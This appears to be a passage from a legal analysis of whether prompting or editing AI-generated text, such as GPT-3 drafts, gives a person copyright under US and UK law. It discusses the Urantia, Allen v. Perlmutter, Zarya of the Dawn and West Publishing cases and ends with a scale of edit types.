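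Guadamuz's last argument fits GPT-3 better than it fits the macaque. It uses section 9(3) of the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act, which covers computer-generated works that have no human author in the usual sense. As the section stood when he wrote, the author of such a work is the person who made the arrangements necessary for its creation. Guadamuz had to apply this by analogy because a monkey is not a computer, though he also quotes a lawyer who argued that a digital camera is one. GPT-3's text is computer-generated, so it needs no analogy. A person could therefore have a claim to unedited GPT-3 prose in the UK that would fail in the United States.

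### A book by celestial beings

In 1990 Kristen Maaherra, a devoted reader of the *Urantia Book*, made a study aid containing its entire text and gave it away on computer disks. The Urantia Foundation, which had published the book in 1955, sued her. Both sides believed that spiritual beings had composed the words and delivered them through a patient of Dr Sadler, a Chicago psychiatrist. Sadler had formed a group of five or six followers, called the Contact Commission, which joined a larger circle in putting questions to the beings. The answers became the Urantia Papers. Maaherra admitted copying the book but argued that it had no valid copyright, partly because no human had created it.

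The Ninth Circuit agreed with Maaherra about the rule. The judges said that copyright law does not exist to protect the creations of divine beings, and that the book needed "some element of human creativity". They saw no need to decide where the words had come from. But they found the human element in the questions that the Commission's members had chosen and formulated, which had shaped the structure of the Papers, the arrangement of the revelations within each one and the order of the Papers. That met the very low standard in *Feist*. The judges also upheld the Foundation's renewal of its copyright and ruled that Maaherra had infringed it.

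They stressed that she had copied the whole book word for word, including the selection and arrangement. A single revelation taken out of context would be like a fact, which anyone may use. They cited a 1941 case in which the author of another supposedly dictated book sued a religious group for using the same revelations. The group, which had written its own text and had not copied the arrangement, won the case.

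Urantia went further than Naruto's case because the judges had to decide what the humans owned. They mentioned in passing that computer-generated works had recently caused "considerable controversy". The U.S. Copyright Office later relied on the decision when it told applicants that a person may select or arrange AI material creatively enough to have a copyright in the result, while the material itself stays unprotected. The Office's 2025 report could easily mislead readers, because its main text says that the Ninth Circuit held the celestial text unprotectable, and only a footnote adds that the compilation had a copyright.

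### From revelations to machine drafts

The main point from Urantia that applies to GPT-3 text is that an editor can own something without being the author of the sentences. If a rival reprinted the Guardian's whole GPT-3 column, the Guardian could therefore argue much as the Foundation did, because the rival would have taken Fontanella-Khan's selection along with the words. If the rival copied only a single unedited paragraph, Urantia would not help the Guardian and would probably help the rival.

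The Commission's questions resemble prompts, and the judges counted them in favour of copyright, but only in the structure and order of a long book. They gave the Foundation no rights in the wording of any particular answer. Someone who types one request and gets back one column has arranged very little. The blogger who gave a later version of GPT-3 a new key sentence for each paragraph did something more like the Commission's work, because the order of the key sentences determined the order of the essay.

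The human contribution may also have been smaller than the judges thought. In a later case about the same book, the Tenth Circuit (2003) wrote that the Commission had typed the papers, corrected only spelling and capitalization, and left the arrangement unchanged. The *September 1, 1997 Maaherra Motion* (1997), filed less than three months after Maaherra lost her appeal, quotes an admission by the Foundation that the celestial source of each Paper had fixed that Paper's arrangement. Maaherra had a strong interest in making this point, but the admission came from her opponent. If it is right, the human contribution within each Paper consisted of the questions. Nobody can now compare the questions with the answers because, according to the Tenth Circuit, the Commission destroyed all its documents about them.

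The comparison with facts does not fully fit GPT-3's text either. Believers regard a revelation as a truth that the beings disclosed, so the judges could treat it like an entry in a directory. Much of what GPT-3 writes is opinion or fiction, and its sentences differ from other expression only in that no human wrote them. A rival may still be free to copy them, but the reason is that copyright requires a human author, not that facts have no author.

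Urantia also involved a human who had written the words down. The Tenth Circuit describes 196 handwritten papers that came from the patient. A court with no view about celestial beings might have suspected that he had composed them himself and was therefore the book's ordinary human author. Neither side wanted to say so, and the judges took the case as the parties presented it. When GPT-3 writes a draft, no human writes the words down as the patient did, so a judge who doubts that the editor wrote a sentence has no other human to credit with it.

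## Does writing the prompts make the user the author?

In January 2025 the U.S. Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone do not make a user the author of the output, at least with the systems then generally available. About half of the more than 10,000 comments it had received on AI dealt with what copyright should cover, and most commenters agreed that a simple prompt is not enough. Universal Music Group compared the user to someone who asks a musician friend for "a pretty love song in a major key" and then claims to co-own the song. The main dispute is about long, detailed prompts and prompts that users revise dozens or hundreds of times until they like the result.

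A prompt can have its own copyright if it is creative enough. This copyright gives the prompt's writer no rights in the output, just as the copyright in a letter to a portrait painter does not extend to the portrait.

### How the Office reached its conclusion

Copyright does not cover ideas, and according to the U.S. Copyright Office, a prompt is essentially an instruction that conveys an idea of what the user wants. The Office accepted that a very detailed prompt may also contain expression the user hopes to see in the output, but said that such a prompt does not control what the system does with that expression.

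To show how much of an image the system determines, the Office asked Google's chatbot Gemini for a photograph of a bespectacled cat in a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe, and added terms for the weather, lighting and focus. The picture included the glasses and the pipe but not the "highly detailed wood" the prompt requested. Gemini also filled in what the prompt left out, such as the cat's breed, pose and expression, and added a human hand holding the newspaper. The Office thought users had even less control over systems that rewrite a prompt before acting on it, as ChatGPT did when it passed requests to OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 3.

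The Office then ran the same prompt again and got a very different cat, which it took as further evidence that the user was not in control. But the lack of control doesn't depend on this variation. With the temperature close to zero, GPT-3 would return nearly the same text every time, and the user would still not have chosen the words.

The last step in the argument is that repeatedly revising a prompt does not make the user the author. The time and effort do not count, because in *Feist* the US Supreme Court rejected labour as a basis for copyright. A revised prompt also works the same way as the first, so the user is "re-rolling" the dice. This produces more outputs to choose from but gives the user no more control over any of them.

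The cat experiment is weak evidence for such a general conclusion. The Office wrote the prompt itself, and much of it consists of stock photographic terms. The experiment shows that this prompt left a great deal unspecified, but it doesn't show that every prompt must do so.

### Describing a work and dictating it

The legal support is stronger, because courts had already heard cases in which people commissioned a work and then claimed to be its author. The U.S. Copyright Office relied on these cases in its report and discussed some of them more fully in its brief in *Allen v. Perlmutter*, *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026).

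In *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid* (1989), a nonprofit conceived a sculpture and asked an artist to make it. The Supreme Court said that the author is generally the person who "translates an idea into a fixed, tangible expression". The artist qualified because he had sketched the design and carried it out. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, the D.C. Circuit had made clear that commissioning the sculpture and giving detailed directions were not enough to make the nonprofit an author, although the trial court still had to decide whether it was a joint author.

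*S.O.S. v. Payday* (1989) is closer to prompting. A company's liaison to a team of programmers told them what tasks the software should perform and how it should sort data. She wrote no code and knew no computer language. The Ninth Circuit held that she was not an author, and remarked that someone who supplies the idea for a program is no more its author than someone who supplies the disk. A year later, in *M.G.B. Homes v. Ameron Homes*, the Eleventh Circuit rejected the claim of a builder who had given a draughtsman a thumbnail sketch of a floor plan and approved the finished drawings.

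*Andrien v. Southern Ocean County Chamber of Commerce* (1991) was more favorable to the person giving instructions. Andrien assembled a set of maps and took them to a printer, whose staff matched the scales, relettered the street names and marked diving sites under his direction. The Third Circuit held that he could be the author even though others had made the physical copy, because he had directed the work in specific detail and they had not changed the substance of his expression. The judges pointed out that novelists do not have to run the printing press. But the person giving instructions can claim authorship this way only if whoever carries them out does "rote or mechanical transcription", with no "intellectual modification".

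So a person is the author of a letter they dictate to a typist, but not of one they get by telling an assistant to write politely to the bank and ask for more time. The brief that Porr and Fontanella-Khan gave GPT-3 for the Guardian's column is much more like the request to the assistant, because GPT-3 produced eight different articles from it, and a typist would have typed only what was dictated.

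In these cases, a court that ruled against the person with the idea usually had another human to recognise as the author. A model cannot be an author, so a ruling against the user who prompted it leaves the text with no author. That does not make the user the author by default. The judges in *S.O.S.* and *M.G.B. Homes* held that the claimant had contributed only ideas, rather than simply preferring the better of two claims, and an idea does not become expression just because nobody else can own the result.

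### Detailed prompts

Three law professors, Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag, told the U.S. Copyright Office that a user should be considered the author of an image if the prompt is so detailed that the output reflects the user's "original conception of the work". This is close to the language of *Sarony*, in which the Supreme Court said that photographs can have copyright so far as they represent the author's "original intellectual conceptions". Another commenter, Christa Laser, said that detailed prompts give users remarkable control over lighting, pose, style, expressions and setting, which are similar to the things the photographer in *Sarony* had arranged.

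The Office answered that a conception is not enough; the user must also control how the system expresses it. Sarony had that control because he posed Wilde himself. A user who types "leaning forward, pensive" leaves how far Wilde leans and what pensive looks like up to the system. The Intellectual Property Owners Association objected that a user who asks for an underwater city will get an underwater city. That is true, but countless pictures would satisfy the request, so the example mostly supports the Office's position.

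The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The Authors Guild and Daniel Gervais, a law professor, generally opposed treating prompting as authorship, but both accepted that a prompt might occasionally be detailed enough to make the user an author. Gervais described this exception as a case where the user's creative choices are directly perceptible in the output. If such cases can occur, the question is how often they do, which a single test with a cat cannot answer.

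The Kernochan Center argued that if copyright in a prompt extended to all the outputs it might produce, the user would come close to owning a method of generating works, which section 102(b) does not allow. This is a sound objection to claiming every possible output, but it has less force against Samuelson, Sprigman and Sag, who would make the user the author of a particular output that reflects the user's conception.

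### Authorship by adoption

Some commenters argued that the user becomes the author of a result by accepting it. Under this theory of authorship by adoption, a person can become the author of something unplanned by choosing to keep it.

*Alfred Bell & Co. v. Catalda Fine Arts* (1951) concerned mezzotint engravings of paintings in the public domain. The defendant said the engravings were mere copies. The Second Circuit found them different enough to have their own copyright, and added that even accidental differences might qualify. A copyist who produced a variation because of bad eyesight or a shock from a clap of thunder "may adopt it as his and copyright it". The Evangelical Christian Publishers Association applied similar reasoning to prompting when it told the U.S. Copyright Office that someone who re-enters prompts until the output matches the desired expression is no different from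 a painter who keeps dabbing at a canvas until it matches the vision.

Jane Ginsburg and Luke Ali Budiardjo had already rejected the theory in *Authors and Machines* (2019), which the Office quotes. They reasoned that if someone could claim authorship by approving a finished work, without helping to give it physical form, the wrong person would be the author under copyright law. That person would also get rights in an idea, because an idea is all they had before the work appeared. Gervais argued similarly that a gallery visitor who wants a picture of an elephant at sunset, with trees in the distance, does not become the painter by finding exactly that on the wall.

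In its court brief, the U.S. Copyright Office also argued that the remark about thunder in *Alfred Bell* was unnecessary to the decision and so does not bind later courts. More importantly, the copyist in the example made the accidental mark. The Second Circuit was saying that people can be the authors of their own slips, not that they can adopt expression that came from somewhere else. This is the better reading, and it leaves the theory with little support in the case that inspired it.

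An editor who reads a paragraph by GPT-3, likes it and leaves it unchanged has adopted it in this sense. If the theory were right, the editor would be the author of every sentence that survived, and the amount of editing would hardly matter.

### Jackson Pollock's paint

Some commenters compared prompting to Jackson Pollock's drip painting. Pollock did not control exactly where the paint landed, and nobody doubts that he was the author.

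The U.S. Copyright Office replied that Pollock did much more than imagine a painting. He chose the colours, number of layers, depth of texture and placement of each addition, and carried out these choices with his own body. The Kernochan Center accepted that some randomness is compatible with authorship if the person can "constrain or channel" what the program does. The Office likened picking from outputs that nobody controlled to tending a garden.

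The point about Pollock's body is weak, because the Office agrees that an author need not physically make the work. A better distinction is that his decisions accumulated. Each throw of paint landed on the earlier ones, which stayed on the canvas and affected what he did next. A user who discards an output and runs a new prompt does not build up a work in this way. But some users keep a draft and change it bit by bit, and the comparison fits them much better.

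### Can editing be separated from prompting?

Edward Lee, a law professor at Chicago-Kent, made the fullest case against the Office in *Prompting Progress* (2024). He argued that a person is an author if they contribute a bare minimum of creativity to originating the work, and that selecting or arranging elements can be enough. On this view, many prompted works qualify, though not all. Lee objected that the Constitution, the Copyright Act and Supreme Court decisions don't support the Office's demands for control, prediction and the absence of randomness, and that inventors face no such demands even though the same clause of the Constitution covers them. He also argued that his approach fits the one emerging in the European Union, China and South Korea.

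In the 2025 report, the Office accepted that some AI tools let users control individual elements of a picture. With "inpainting", for example, a user marks one region of an image and the system regenerates only that region from a new prompt. The Office said the result could be copyrighted if the changes were original enough. Lee welcomed this but did not think such editing could be separated from iterative prompting. In *Jason Allen hires Ryan Abbott in case v. Copyright Office* (2025), on his blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, he called the difference "a distinction without a difference", because a user can select and arrange elements by either method.

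A reader replied to Lee's post with the example of a user who has a picture of a beach with a seagull and wants a sandpiper instead. The user might mark the area around the gull and ask for a sandpiper there, which leaves the rest of the beach untouched. The user might instead tell the system to replace the gull, which lets the system place the new bird but should still preserve the beach. Or the user might change "bird" to "sandpiper" in the original prompt and run it again. The new picture may well have a sandpiper, but it may also have a sunset, calmer waves and a woman in a beach chair.

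Lee is right that it should not matter whether the user edits by typing a prompt or moving a mouse. But the example shows a difference between changing a work and replacing it, and only running the prompt again is "re-rolling" in the Office's sense. The same difference exists in text. A user who tells a model to change one word in the second sentence and leave the rest alone is editing, while a user who asks for another version "but sadder" may get an entirely new text.

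### Allen v. Perlmutter

Jason Allen's suit against the Copyright Office may produce the first American ruling on whether prompting can amount to authorship. Allen used Midjourney, a program that generates images from prompts, to make "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial", which won a state art competition. In September 2022 he applied to register it, naming himself as the sole author and not mentioning AI, but the Office learned from press coverage that he had used it.

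According to the U.S. Copyright Office's brief, Allen said he had entered prompts "at least 624 times". Each time, Midjourney returned a grid of four images. He had it produce variations of one he liked, and eventually accepted one of the variations. He then enlarged it, corrected flaws in Photoshop and enlarged it again with other software. He refused to reveal the prompts, saying this could be like "explaining a magic trick", and described them only in general terms, such as subject, tone, colours, composition and era.

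The Office offered to consider registering Allen's own changes if he added a disclaimer to the application excluding machine-generated material from his claim, but he wanted to register the whole image. The Office refused the application, then refused it twice more on reconsideration, and Allen sued in September 2024. Ryan Abbott, who had represented Thaler, later took on the case. Lee observed that Allen is a much better client for testing the question because Thaler never claimed to have created his picture.

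In August 2025 Allen asked the court to rule for him without a trial. IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025) summarises the motion. Allen relied on *Feist* for the principle that copyright requires very little creativity, and on *Sarony* for the principle that a person can be an author while using a machine and assistants. He argued that his hundreds of prompts showed that he was working towards a specific mental conception. He also accused the Office of trying to "police a creator's methods", and said that unforeseen results are fundamental to the creative process.

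The Office replied on 16 January 2026 and asked the court to rule in its favour instead. It argued that most of the image's creativity did not come from Allen, but said it had never called the image uncreative. It cited instructions in which Midjourney advised users to write short, simple sentences and warned that asking for a party with "no cake" would probably produce a cake. It pointed to the prompt "celadon owl pitcher", which had produced twelve quite different pitchers. Nothing in the record suggested that Allen's first 623 prompts had affected how Midjourney processed the 624th.

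That last point is the most damaging because it means his choices did not build on one another as Pollock's did. The number 624 proves little by itself. Allen treats it as a sign of creative control and the Office as a sign that control was missing, but a portrait photographer may also take hundreds of frames. The text of the prompts would help, but Allen withheld it, which made it almost impossible to show that they contained expression rather than ideas. He also seems to have given up part of the argument from adoption, since he concedes in his motion that picking one shell on a beach may not make someone its owner.

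The parties also disagree about the law the judge should apply, and that dispute may depend on how much respect the Office's view deserves. The Office asked for the "very deferential" review that courts give an agency's factual findings. But in 2024 the Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright* that judges must interpret statutes for themselves. Battat (2026), a student note in the Connecticut Law Review, argues that authorship is a mixed question of law and fact, but mainly one of law. If so, the judge might defer to the Office's account of how Midjourney works but would decide independently whether Allen's part in the process made him an author.

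Allen filed his last reply on 27 February 2026. The law firm McBrayer expected a ruling in the second or third quarter of the year, and the case was still pending on 28 May, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026). Even if Allen wins, he may not get a certificate. The Office maintains that the court could only tell it to reconsider the application.

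### When the output is text too

A ruling about Allen's image would apply only loosely to GPT-3, because a written prompt differs much more from a picture than from an article. Several commenters told the U.S. Copyright Office that moving from one medium to another requires interpretation, which the system supplies. The music generator Udio, for example, warns users that no text can fully define a piece of music. A prompt for an article, however, can contain the article's exact words.

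Suppose that someone wants a model to write the opening of a story. They could prompt it in any of these ways:

- "Write the sad opening of a story about a lighthouse keeper."
- "Open with a lighthouse keeper counting the tins in his pantry. There is one more than yesterday. Don't mention the sea until the last line."
- "Begin with this sentence: There were eleven tins on Monday and twelve on Tuesday."

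The request for a sad opening is only an idea, so a user who gets a good paragraph in return is in the same position as the woman in *S.O.S.* The sentence about Monday and Tuesday is dictation, so it belongs to the user, just as the opening lines of the Guardian's column belong to whoever wrote them.

The instructions about the pantry are a harder case. The user supplied the incident and the order of events, and the model supplied the wording. Copyright in fiction can cover a sufficiently detailed plot as well as the exact words, so a user who wrote a long, specific outline might own the sequence of events in the finished story but not its sentences. Retelling the same events in new words might then infringe the user's copyright, though copying a phrase of the model's would not. Three short instructions are probably too little for this, but a ten-page outline might be enough.

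The Office's reasoning leaves room for such a claim. The Office treats human-written material that a user gives the system to rework as an expressive input, and says that the human author keeps the copyright in whatever remains perceptible in the output. In one of its examples, a user has a system convert a first-person story to the third person. The converted story would still contain most of the author's sentences. An outline would be less visible in the output, but the principle is similar, and the claim rests on what the user wrote rather than on prompting.

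The blanket statement about "prompts alone" is therefore too broad when applied to a text's structure, but nearly right when applied to its wording. The more of the wording a prompt determines, the more of the text the user has already written, and if a prompt determined all of it, the model would only reproduce what the user wrote. The Office made a similar point in a footnote, saying that such complete control would raise questions about the usefulness of AI in creative expression.

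### Closer obedience and longer drafts

The U.S. Copyright Office limited its conclusion to the technology of early 2025. It said that its answer might change if users gained more control, and that more automation might strengthen it. Models now give users more control by following long, specific instructions more closely, but they also automate more of the work, since they can plan, write and revise a long document after a single request.

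Models that follow prompts more closely weaken the Office's evidence more than its legal argument. A newer system might include the detailed wood and leave out the human hand, but it would still determine whatever the user had not mentioned. If a user gives thirty instructions for a 2,000-word essay, a model that follows all thirty still writes the other sentences as it would have anyway. The commissioning cases also did not depend on whether the people hired had followed instructions. The woman in *S.O.S.* would not have become an author if the programmers had given her exactly the software she described.

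Better instruction-following matters more when a user revises an existing draft. The U.S. Copyright Office acknowledged in its brief that image models released in early 2025 offer some ability to edit a picture step by step in plain English, and said that Allen's case does not concern them. A writer can do the same with text, for instance by telling a model to move the third paragraph to the top, cut the joke and replace the last sentence with one the writer supplies. Each instruction changes part of the text and leaves the rest as it was, so the user's decisions accumulate, and "re-rolling" describes this process poorly. Whether those decisions are enough for copyright is a question about editing, even though the user never changed the draft directly.

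Longer autonomous drafting has the opposite effect. A user who once had to ask GPT-3 for each paragraph, as the blogger did with a later version of the model, can now ask for the whole essay and leave the topic of each paragraph to the model. The new request may be as short as the old one, but it determines a much smaller share of the choices in the result. The Office described a milder version of this effect when it warned that automatic rewriting of prompts might reduce users' control.

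The problem is acute in software, where many people now practise "vibe coding", describing a program in ordinary language and letting a model write the code. Lee argues in *Vibe Coding Authorship* that a person is still an author if they make an original selection and arrangement, for example in how the parts of the program fit together. But he accepts that this copyright is thin and protects only against nearly identical copies, and he suggests that Congress consider a new, limited right if that proves inadequate. For prose, the same approach might let a user stop someone from reprinting a whole essay, but it would not make the user the owner of each sentence the model wrote.

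## How much must a human edit before copyright arises?

A person who edits a machine draft gets a copyright in the edits if they contain original expression. American law sets no minimum number of changed words. The editor must have made the changes independently and with at least the slight creativity that *Feist* requires, which courts and the Copyright Office judge case by case. Because labour does not count, an editor may own nothing after a week of correcting commas, but would own the copyright in an original new opening that took two minutes to write.

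The editor therefore does not have to transform the whole draft. If an editor rewrites one paragraph of a twenty-paragraph essay, copyright arises in that paragraph but not in the other nineteen. The hard cases are texts with many slight changes and no large one.

### How the Copyright Office treats modified output

In its 2023 guidance, the U.S. Copyright Office told applicants that a person may modify AI material "to such a degree that the modifications meet the standard for copyright protection". This is nearly circular, but a footnote connects it to an older rule in the Office's manual. Under that rule, someone who modifies an existing work can register the new authorship if there is enough of it. The Office developed the rule for works such as revised editions and adaptations, so it treats a person who edits GPT-3's prose much like one who edits an old book.

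The U.S. Copyright Office took the same approach in its 2025 report. The Kernochan Center had argued that changes to AI output should be assessed in the same way as "editorial or other changes to a ...". The Office broadly agreed, but noted that a derivative work must start from an earlier work of the kind copyright law covers. A Victorian novel still qualifies after its copyright has ended, but in the Office's view a purely machine-generated text never does, because it has no human author. An edited machine draft is therefore not strictly a derivative work, though the Office considers the comparison helpful.

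This reservation probably doesn't reduce editors' protection. The Copyright Act protects original works of authorship in general, and a sentence that a person wrote qualifies whatever the legal status of the sentences around it. But the reservation does mean that the older cases about revised texts apply to machine drafts only by analogy.

The U.S. Copyright Office gave no example of a textual edit that would be enough. Its main illustration is a picture of a meadow trail, which a Midjourney user turns into a meadow stream by inpainting. By January 2025 the Office had registered hundreds of works containing AI material, and a year later, in its brief in *Allen v. Perlmutter*, it put the number in the thousands. These figures are weak evidence about edited prose, because one common type of application combines AI images with human-written text.

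For text, the U.S. Copyright Office mentioned "canvas", a ChatGPT feature for working on a document with the model. Users can change the text themselves, highlight a passage for the model to work on, ask for suggestions, adjust the length or reading level, or write instructions for particular edits. The Office listed these options together, but they give users very different amounts of control. For example, a user who asks for a lower reading level leaves the new wording to the model.

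The U.S. Copyright Office took the same view in 2023 of a user who tells a model to revise a text to mention a topic or emphasise a point. It also said that it would analyse edits made with Photoshop's AI features as it would other AI output. If the user instead tells the model to delete the second sentence, the deletion is the user's own, because the instruction fully determines the change.

### West's edited court opinions

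Courts have considered in more detail what an editor gains by revising a text that nobody owns. In the Second Circuit's *Matthew Bender & Co. v. West Publ'g Co* (1998), the text was judges' opinions. US federal opinions have no copyright because works of the federal government have none. West, a legal publisher, obtained the opinions from the courts, edited them and sold them in bound volumes. Its position was much like that of someone who edits a machine draft, because it started with words anyone could copy and wanted to stop a rival from copying the edited version.

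The rival was HyperLaw, which sold opinions on CD-ROM. Its president testified that it might eventually copy about half of the Supreme Court and appeals court decisions that West published. HyperLaw planned to remove the summaries and headnotes (short statements of the points of law in each case) that West's staff had written, and it asked the court to declare that West had no copyright in the rest. The manager of West's manuscript department described four kinds of change that would remain:

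- West's editors put the opening details into a standard form. They capitalised the first party on each side, shortened long names, changed "filed" to "decided", and arranged the court, docket number and date in a set order.
- They added information about the lawyers, such as their names, firms and cities.
- They recorded later events, such as an amendment to the opinion or a refusal to rehear the case.
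- They edited the citations, replacing references to obscure or short-lived publications and adding other places where readers could find the same case.

The trial judge found no creativity in any of this, and two of the three appeal judges agreed. They considered how many options West had, whether convention or practical needs ruled most of them out, and whether other editors had made the same choice so often that it had become routine. Any report of a case has to name the parties, the court and the date. There were only two or three realistic ways to present the lawyers' details, so if each publisher owned the version it used, newcomers would have had no useful version left. When a court amended an opinion, the timing and wording of its order usually determined how West could show the amendment. The judges found the citations the closest question, but legal convention determined nearly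 all of West's choices there too.

The judges contrasted this with their earlier decision in *Kregos v. Associated Press*, about a newspaper chart that rated baseball pitchers. Its creator had picked nine statistics from scores available, which allowed thousands of combinations, and the court had held that such a selection could be original. The judges also acknowledged that West had made one creative decision, which was to keep a list of 300 cases it considered so famous that lawyers needed no citation for them. The Second Circuit called the insight behind the list "undeniably creative, but minor", and gave West no credit for it because West had not shown how often it affected the opinions HyperLaw wanted to copy. An editorial judgment can therefore be creative without being clever, but its effect on the text must also be visible.

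### Do many small changes add up?

The majority considered whether West's changes were more creative together than one at a time, but described the citation edits as "a piling up of things that are essentially obvious or trivial". Each edit depended on which case a judge had happened to cite, and no overall purpose connected them.

Judge Sweet dissented. He argued that the Copyright Act protects revisions that are original "as a whole", and that the majority had instead broken West's work into fragments and found each one too small. He noted that Hamlet's soliloquy also consists of words that nobody can own. In his view, West's choices were not inevitable, because the courts' own versions of the opinions differed from West's, and its editors had weighed readability, clarity and whether readers would still be able to find a source. He would have given West a thin copyright, strong enough to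 stop a competitor from scanning its reports word for word.

Sweet's warning about fragments is important for line editing, because almost any change looks trivial by itself. It can usefully be combined with the majority's point about purpose. Suppose one editor changes sixty words in a chatty column to make it dry and formal. Those choices work together to produce an effect that the draft did not have. If another editor changes sixty words to match a newspaper's style guide, the choices follow from the guide, and any other competent editor would have made them too.

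The decision also leaves editors more room to claim copyright than its result suggests. West wanted to leave the judges' words almost exactly as they were, and the majority remarked that in such work "the creative is the enemy of the true". Someone who edits an opinion column drafted by GPT-3 doesn't have to stay that faithful to the draft. The majority also said that even editors who aim at accuracy can be creative, and gave the example of a scholar who reconstructed missing parts of a Dead Sea Scroll by educated guesswork.

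The majority also treated the originality of West's changes as a question of fact, and asked only whether the trial judge had made a clear error. It might therefore have upheld a ruling for West as well. Sweet thought the appeal judges should have decided the question afresh, since nobody disputed what West had done. Under the majority's approach, an appeal court could uphold opposite rulings on similar edits.

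### "Distinguishable" and "substantial" variations

The classic test for copyright in a new version of a public-domain work comes from *Alfred Bell*, a case about mezzotint engravings of old paintings. The new version must be a "distinguishable variation" rather than a mere copy. The engravings met this test because the engravers had interpreted the paintings in another technique, which the judges compared to translating a text.

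In 1976 the same court repeated the phrase in *L. Batlin & Son v. Snyder* but made the test stricter. A new version must show "at least some substantial variation", not a trivial one such as might occur when someone transfers a work to a different medium. The choice between "distinguishable" and "substantial" could change the result for a lightly edited text. A single corrected spelling makes two versions distinguishable, but nobody would call it a substantial variation.

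The majority in the West case quoted both phrases and said that the standard for revised works is essentially the one in *Feist*. Sweet replied that his colleagues were demanding much more than *Feist* did, and more than their own court had previously required of revised works. The better reading is probably that "substantial" here means "more than trivial" rather than "large". *Feist* was decided by a higher court fifteen years after *Batlin*, and it requires very little creativity. On this reading, an editor must do more than make mechanical corrections, but need not change most of the text.

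The revisions in *Weissmann v. Freeman* (1989) were clearly enough. A professor had reworked medical material from earlier publications written jointly with another professor. The new version had different illustrations and captions, references to recent studies, condensed source material, several added passages, a substantially different order and a new section on congenital disorders. In the West case, the Second Circuit said that these changes were neither obvious nor dictated by professional convention, and that they had altered the substance and flow of the piece. *Weissmann* doesn't show where the minimum lies. Most ordinary line editing changes a text more than West's edits did and less than the revisions in *Weissmann* did.

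### Retouching the pictures in *Zarya of the Dawn*

The Copyright Office has applied the same standard to edited AI images. The artist Kris Kashtanova made a comic book, *Zarya of the Dawn*, with pictures from Midjourney. The Office registered it without knowing how the pictures had been made, and reopened the case when it found out. According to Nixon Peabody's *US Copyright Office limits registration for AI-created Zarya of the Dawn* (2023), the Office decided on 21 February 2023 that Kashtanova was the author of the book's text and of the selection and arrangement of its text and pictures, but not of the individual Midjourney images. It cancelled the original registration and issued a narrower one.

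Kashtanova had written the text, so the claim to it caused no difficulty and was not weakened by printing the text next to machine-made pictures. Writing the text did not give Kashtanova a claim to the pictures.

Kashtanova also argued that they had edited some of the pictures personally. Manatt's *A New Dawn for Copyright?* describes one example, a change to the heroine's lips and mouth. *Zarya of the Dawn Expands Copyright Standards for AI-Generated Art* adds that they did this kind of work in Photoshop. The Office, as quoted by Gizmodo, called the changes "too minor and imperceptible to supply the necessary creativity for copyright protection". The Office also rejected an argument based on the time and effort Kashtanova had put into working with Midjourney, the legal news site JD Supra reported.

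The U.S. Copyright Office did not rule out that retouching an AI image could count as authorship. In its 2026 brief, it quoted another part of the same decision, where it had said that Kashtanova's edits to individual images "could provide human authorship" and that the new certificate would not exclude them. Only the work on the lips was clearly not enough, and more substantial retouching might have been.

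Jason Allen's picture suggests that the threshold may be fairly low. An examiner concluded that the picture contained "new creative authorship" after Allen corrected it in Photoshop, although the U.S. Copyright Office says the subjects, poses, composition and lighting are nearly identical in the two versions. If this is right, an edited work can look almost the same as the machine-generated version and still contain something that copyright protects.

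The examiner's remark is not a firm precedent, however. The Office never registered the edits, because Allen would not add the disclaimer. Its final decision was more cautious, saying only that he could apply again and explain why his changes amounted to authorship. It is hard to find a principle that separates his cosmetic repairs from Kashtanova's, except that the Office apparently found his more noticeable.

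The Office was presumably using "imperceptible" to describe the effect on someone looking at the picture. In prose, the equivalent would be an edit that a reader does not notice, such as changing "big" to "large" throughout an article, even though software can detect every changed letter.

### A scale of edits

The invented examples below run from the weakest kind of edit to the strongest. They are very short, and the Copyright Office's regulations exclude single words and short phrases, such as names and titles, from copyright, so the last column assumes the editor made the same kind of change throughout an article.

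| Kind of edit | Machine draft | Edited version | Enough for a copyright? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting spelling and grammar | The ferry were late agian. | The ferry was late again. | No |
| Substituting words | The passengers were very angry. | The passengers were furious. | Usually not, but possible if the changes work together |
| Cutting | The captain, a tall man with a grey beard, apologised and said that he was sorry. | The captain apologised. | Uncertain |
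| Reordering | The islanders waited on the quay all morning. The ferry had sunk in the night. | The ferry had sunk in the night. The islanders waited on the quay all morning. | Uncertain, but likelier in a long text |
| Rewriting a passage | The crossing was rough and many people felt unwell. | By the second buoy even the vicar had asked for a bucket. | Almost certainly |
| Adding new passages | The ferry docked at six. | The ferry docked at six. My grandmother was on the quay in her funeral coat, having assumed the worst. | Yes |

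**Spelling and grammar.** It is settled law that correcting spelling and grammar does not create copyright. In *Grove Press v. Collectors Publication* (1967), a publisher had made about forty thousand changes to an earlier edition of a book, nearly all of them to punctuation, spelling, quotation marks and typographical errors. A federal court in California found the changes trivial and said they took no more skill than a high-school English student has. The legal publisher West at first claimed some creativity in its corrections to judges' prose but later dropped the claim, and the Second Circuit presumed that the corrections were either trivial or approved by the courts. The rules of English leave an editor little choice about how to correct "the ferry were late", so such corrections express nothing of the editor's own, however many there are.

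Replacing "very angry" with "furious" probably doesn't create copyright, because any editor might make that change. The same is true of replacing a term to fit a house style, as West did when it changed "filed" to "decided". The outcome is less clear if an editor changes words throughout a text for a particular effect. An editor who altered the adjectives in the Guardian's GPT-3 column until the reassuring robot sounded menacing would have a good argument for copyright, even without adding a sentence. The West decision leaves that question open.

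Cutting is difficult to classify because the editor adds no words, so all the remaining text came from the machine. But courts have sometimes found originality in leaving things out. In *Key Publications v. Chinatown Today*, the Second Circuit protected a directory of Chinese-American businesses partly because its author had excluded those she did not expect to stay open for long. In *Weissmann*, the same court also counted the condensing of source material in the author's favour.

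An editor who can keep or delete each sentence in a twenty-sentence draft has more than a million (2²⁰) possible results, but most of them would make no sense, and many real cuts are obvious. The captain in the example apologises twice, and any editor would remove one apology. A claim based on cutting is much stronger if competent editors would have disagreed about what to remove, for example if one would have kept the argument and another the jokes.

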